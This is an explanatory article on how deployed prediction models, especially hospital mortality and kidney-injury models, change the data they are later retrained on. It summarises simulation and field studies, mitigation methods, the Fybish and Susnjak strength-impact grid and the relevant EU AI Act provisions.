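*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems to simulate the damage that using a model can do. In the main experiment, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers split the data into ten periods, trained the model on one, and simulated its use in the next. They changed the outcome to survival in a chosen share of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if the warning had saved the patient. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

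After each retraining, the alarm threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths, so the harm from retraining appeared as lower specificity, the share of survivors whom the model does not flag. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Of every 100 survivors, the model would now flag 73 instead of 56.

This is probably because some patients who looked close to death now appear in the data as survivors. The model learns that their symptoms are less dangerous, and it has to flag many more healthy patients to catch the same share of deaths. It also tended to underestimate risk.

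The drop from 0.44 to 0.27 probably overstates the typical loss. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of warnings worked, and to 0.41 when half did. The drop from 0.44 to 0.27 occurred with 5% of warnings working, yet it was proportionally larger than the average loss when half worked, which suggests that chance differences between periods contributed. The altered outcomes also stayed in the data during evaluation, so some of the "false alarms" may be patients whom the simulated warnings saved. The published version of the study, summarised in I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), gives a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

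Another model can also contaminate the data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model for acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney warnings worked, 185 of those patients survived, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. In another simulation, the two models ran together, and acting on one prediction made the other out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct predictions, the share of predictions that were both still valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. An audit of one model alone could attribute the decline to outside change, although the hospital caused it.

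These success rates are simulated, but Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) measured one in practice in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Their model, CHARTwatch, has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and the results were closest to a simulation in which an alert prevents the event in 10% of cases. At that rate, each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. This is better evidence about the size of the problem in one hospital, though the retraining was still simulated. The problem may be small for a hospital that rarely retrains, but one that retrains every month should measure its own success rate first.

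Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a score that already prompts treatment makes the new score miscalibrated, and that performance can get worse even when the fitting procedure improves.

### When wrong predictions come true

Error amplification is the opposite problem. It is a self-fulfilling loop like the earlier life-support example, but it starts with a wrong prediction of death. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* with 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death.

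Without the model, 100 of 1,000 patients would die and 900 would survive. In the worst case, every patient the model wrongly flags dies because of the prediction. If it wrongly flags 20% of the 900, the hospital records 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model's errors. Most of the deaths in the data for a refit would then come from those errors.

Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained once on the earliest data, but with feedback the unchanged model did better. In one test, the false positive rate kept rising while AUC stayed stable, because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order but flagged more and more of them. Refitting on only the latest year's data, which earlier research had recommended for changes in the outside world, was among the worst choices.

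In Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, the researchers looked for settings that slow the damage:

- **The threshold.** The threshold with the best initial score on F1, a common measure that balances missed cases and false alarms, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold, with a 9% rate, gave better long-term results.
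- **The model's complexity.** When the false positive rate started at 20%, simple logistic regression deteriorated much less than a four-layer neural network, which could fit the false labels more closely. Standard methods that restrain a network, such as randomly switching off parts of it during training, also helped substantially.
- **The data that the refit uses.** If the hospital kept all its old data, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones. If it discarded old data as it went, frequent updates were significantly worse.

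These experiments mostly assume that doctors always follow the model and that every false prediction of death comes true. When only some errors came true, the model deteriorated less. The results are therefore useful for judging which choices are safer, but not for predicting how fast a hospital's model will fail.

### Which records to leave out

If a hospital has to retrain its model, it can remove from the training data the outcomes that the model may have altered. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, the best simple method was to drop every new patient the model had flagged. In the earlier study, this worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false labels, which is possible only in a simulation.

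Which records are suspect depends on the direction of the feedback. They are the flagged patients who died if predictions are self-fulfilling, and the flagged patients who survived if predictions are self-defeating. Colacci and colleagues found that removing the survivors' records in the self-defeating case may help, but doing so also distorts the risk. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have died without a warning and warnings prevent 4 of those deaths, removing the 64 survivors leaves only patients who died. A model retrained on the remaining records may still rank patients well, but its predicted percentages will be far too high unless the hospital recalibrates them on a holdout group.

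Vaid and colleagues tested two methods: dropping patients whose predictions doctors had acted on, and adding a feature that marked those patients. Neither fully restored performance, and models tended to rely too heavily on the feature. Both methods also require the hospital to record which predictions doctors acted on. Without those records, it may have to exclude every flagged patient.

### Anticipating the reaction

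Other methods estimate how deploying a model will change the data, and aim for the performatively optimal model instead of retraining repeatedly until the model stops changing.

A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Ordinary training computes it as if the data were fixed, while performative gradient descent also counts the change in loss caused by the data shifting in response to the model.

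Suppose a clinic publishes one readmission rate, θ, for a group of patients and offers more appointments when θ is higher. The actual rate is m = 0.4 − 0.5θ. For squared error, the gradient is

2(θ − m) + m′ · (1 − 2θ)

where m′ is the change in the actual rate per unit of θ, here −0.5. At θ = 0.30, the actual rate is 0.25. The first term is 0.10, so ordinary retraining would lower θ to 0.25. The second term is −0.20, so the total is −0.10, and raising θ reduces the loss. Following the full gradient leads to θ = 0.325, while retraining settles at 0.267. At the higher value, 23.75% of patients return, compared with 26.7%. Accuracy and the patients' interests agree in this example, but in the earlier example of the biased coin, the optimal model pushed more people into default.

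The clinic has to estimate m′ by publishing different values of θ. If θ = 0.20 gives a 30% readmission rate and θ = 0.30 gives 25%, the estimate is −0.5. But if the clinic tries the values one after the other and a bad winter adds six points to the second rate, the rates are 30% and 31%. The estimate becomes +0.1, the gradient becomes positive, and the clinic lowers θ when it should raise it. Randomly assigning patients to the two values over the same period prevents this error. Even then, with 1,000 patients at each value, the margin of error on m′ is about ±0.4.

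The operator can instead model the response first, by fitting a formula such as m = a + bθ in this example, and then calculate the best θ from it. Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method of this kind. It can use the records of all past versions, but it relies on the formula having the right shape. If the clinic runs out of appointments once θ reaches 0.30, the fitted line will predict benefits that never occur. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the estimation step always adds some error. They also note that an operator who knows the response well enough to simulate it can retrain many times without exposing anyone to the intermediate versions.

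One response is to train a classifier that resists the drift. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) trained a neural network, GDAN, on labelled data from before a model's release and just after it. One part of the network learns features that are the same in both datasets and uses them to classify cases. Another part learns to turn the changed cases back into what they would have looked like before the release, so that the old model can score them.

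The researchers tested it on a modified version of the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, in which applicants game some of their features. The table gives the accuracy when the shifts always went in the same direction.

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 71.5% | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| Old model, on cases that GDAN changed back | 72.7% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
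| GDAN's own classifier | 76.0% | 71.9% | 56.8% |
| Model retrained every round | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

GDAN's classifier beat retraining for five rounds and then fell below even the unchanged model. When the direction of the shifts changed with each retraining, it beat retraining for three rounds, and its accuracy was 51.6% by the tenth. The retrained model got the true outcomes immediately, but a lender would have to wait for them, so GDAN is most promising for the months before outcomes arrive. It also assumes that applicants' records have changed but their finances have not. If applicants have really improved their finances, changing their records back would penalise them.

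The evidence for all of these methods is thin where it matters most, with real people:

| Method | Data it needs | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Performative gradients | Data from several slightly different models, ideally in use at the same time | Mainly theory and simulated reactions |
| Response model first | Data from varied models, and a formula for the reaction | Mainly theory and simulated reactions |
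| Scoring rule adjusted for gaming | An experiment on how easily people change each behaviour | Björkegren and colleagues' field experiment in Nairobi, with cash rewards |
| GDAN | Labelled cases from before and after the first shift | Real credit records with simulated reactions, and synthetic spam data |

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) surveyed 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and concluded that many of the proposed algorithms have been demonstrated only on theoretical models or synthetic data. They call for comparisons in real use.

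### Should the influence be counteracted or used?

These methods can all reduce the error, but that is not always the goal. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi contrasts. On the mitigation view, a forecaster should model people's reactions and adjust the forecast to counteract their effect. On the appraisal view, a forecast's influence on people can be good, and a forecaster may judge a model partly by the outcomes it causes.

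If a pandemic forecast of 10,000 deaths prompts precautions and 2,000 people die, the forecast was wrong but useful. A forecaster who favors mitigation would look for the number that stays correct after people respond to it. That protects trust in later forecasts, but a lower number might prompt fewer precautions. A forecaster who favors appraisal could publish the number that saves the most lives, even if it is exaggerated. The public would then have good reason to doubt the next forecast, and someone would have to decide which outcomes justify exaggeration.

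Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory. The appraisal view can let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility, and the mitigation view can throw away real benefits.

Part of the dispute disappears if the forecaster publishes a forecast for each action, such as 10,000 deaths without precautions and 2,000 with them. The forecaster can report both numbers honestly, and people can still debate which action to take. This is the reason to change the decision rather than the forecast. Publishing separate forecasts works less well when no single decision-maker controls the response, as with a published credit rating, where the rating sets the price.

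### A matrix of strength and impact

Fybish and Susnjak propose a grid for deciding how much effort to spend on a model. It rates the model low, medium or high on strength, the extent to which the model changes its own data, and on impact, the seriousness of the consequences of that change. A hurricane forecast has great social importance but low impact in this sense, because it does not alter the hurricane.

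| Zone | Cells | Example | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Low strength, low or medium impact | Forecasts of retail demand | Monitor for outside drift and retrain automatically |
| Algorithmic management | Medium or high strength, low impact | Music recommendations | Repeated retraining, or methods that seek the optimum |
| Governance | Any strength, high impact | Bail decisions, credit scoring | Avoid automatic retraining; redesign the model around the outcome people want |

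The written definitions leave out models with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as surge pricing for taxis, although the paper suggests algorithmic methods for its examples of such models. Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a model in a cell is subjective. They rate credit scoring as high in strength because a score can directly cause a default, but Karlan and Zinman's trial found little evidence that higher interest rates caused defaults on short loans. An operator should therefore place a model by its measured effect, using the noise method for instance, rather than by its industry.

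### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs of later operations, and must take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This requirement could apply to the kidney and mortality models in Vaid's simulation.

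The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. Its wording on feedback is also ambiguous. A model that a lender refits by hand once a year may not "continue to learn", and a self-fulfilling forecast that proves accurate may not count as biased.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can find the binding date in the Act's current consolidated text.

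### When the cause stays uncertain

An operator often has to act before knowing the cause, and one of the two possible mistakes usually does more harm than the other. Suppose a model predicts a 40% readmission rate for 100 flagged patients, and only 20% return. Either the follow-up appointments prevented half of the readmissions, or a new drug has lowered everyone's risk and the appointments no longer matter. Retraining would lower the scores and end the appointments, even if they were working.

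Retraining saves 100 appointments whether or not the appointments were working. If they were, it also causes 20 more readmissions. If one readmission costs as much as 30 appointments, those readmissions cost as much as 600 appointments. Retraining then makes sense only if the chance that the appointments were working is below one in six, so weak evidence for the drug is not enough.

The hospital can first check, at no risk to patients, whether readmissions also fell at similar hospitals that do not use the model. They should have if the drug is the cause. If that comparison is unavailable or unclear, the hospital could use the retrained model for a random 100 of the next 200 patients whom the old model flags. Readmission rates of 20% and 40% in the two groups would differ by about three standard errors. In the worst case, the test would cause about 20 readmissions, so the hospital should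 check the results as they arrive and stop early if a gap appears.

If even that is unacceptable, the hospital can keep using the current model while the retrained one scores the same patients without anyone being shown the results. This identifies the patients who would lose their appointments, so doctors can review those cases before anything changes, but it does not reveal the cause.
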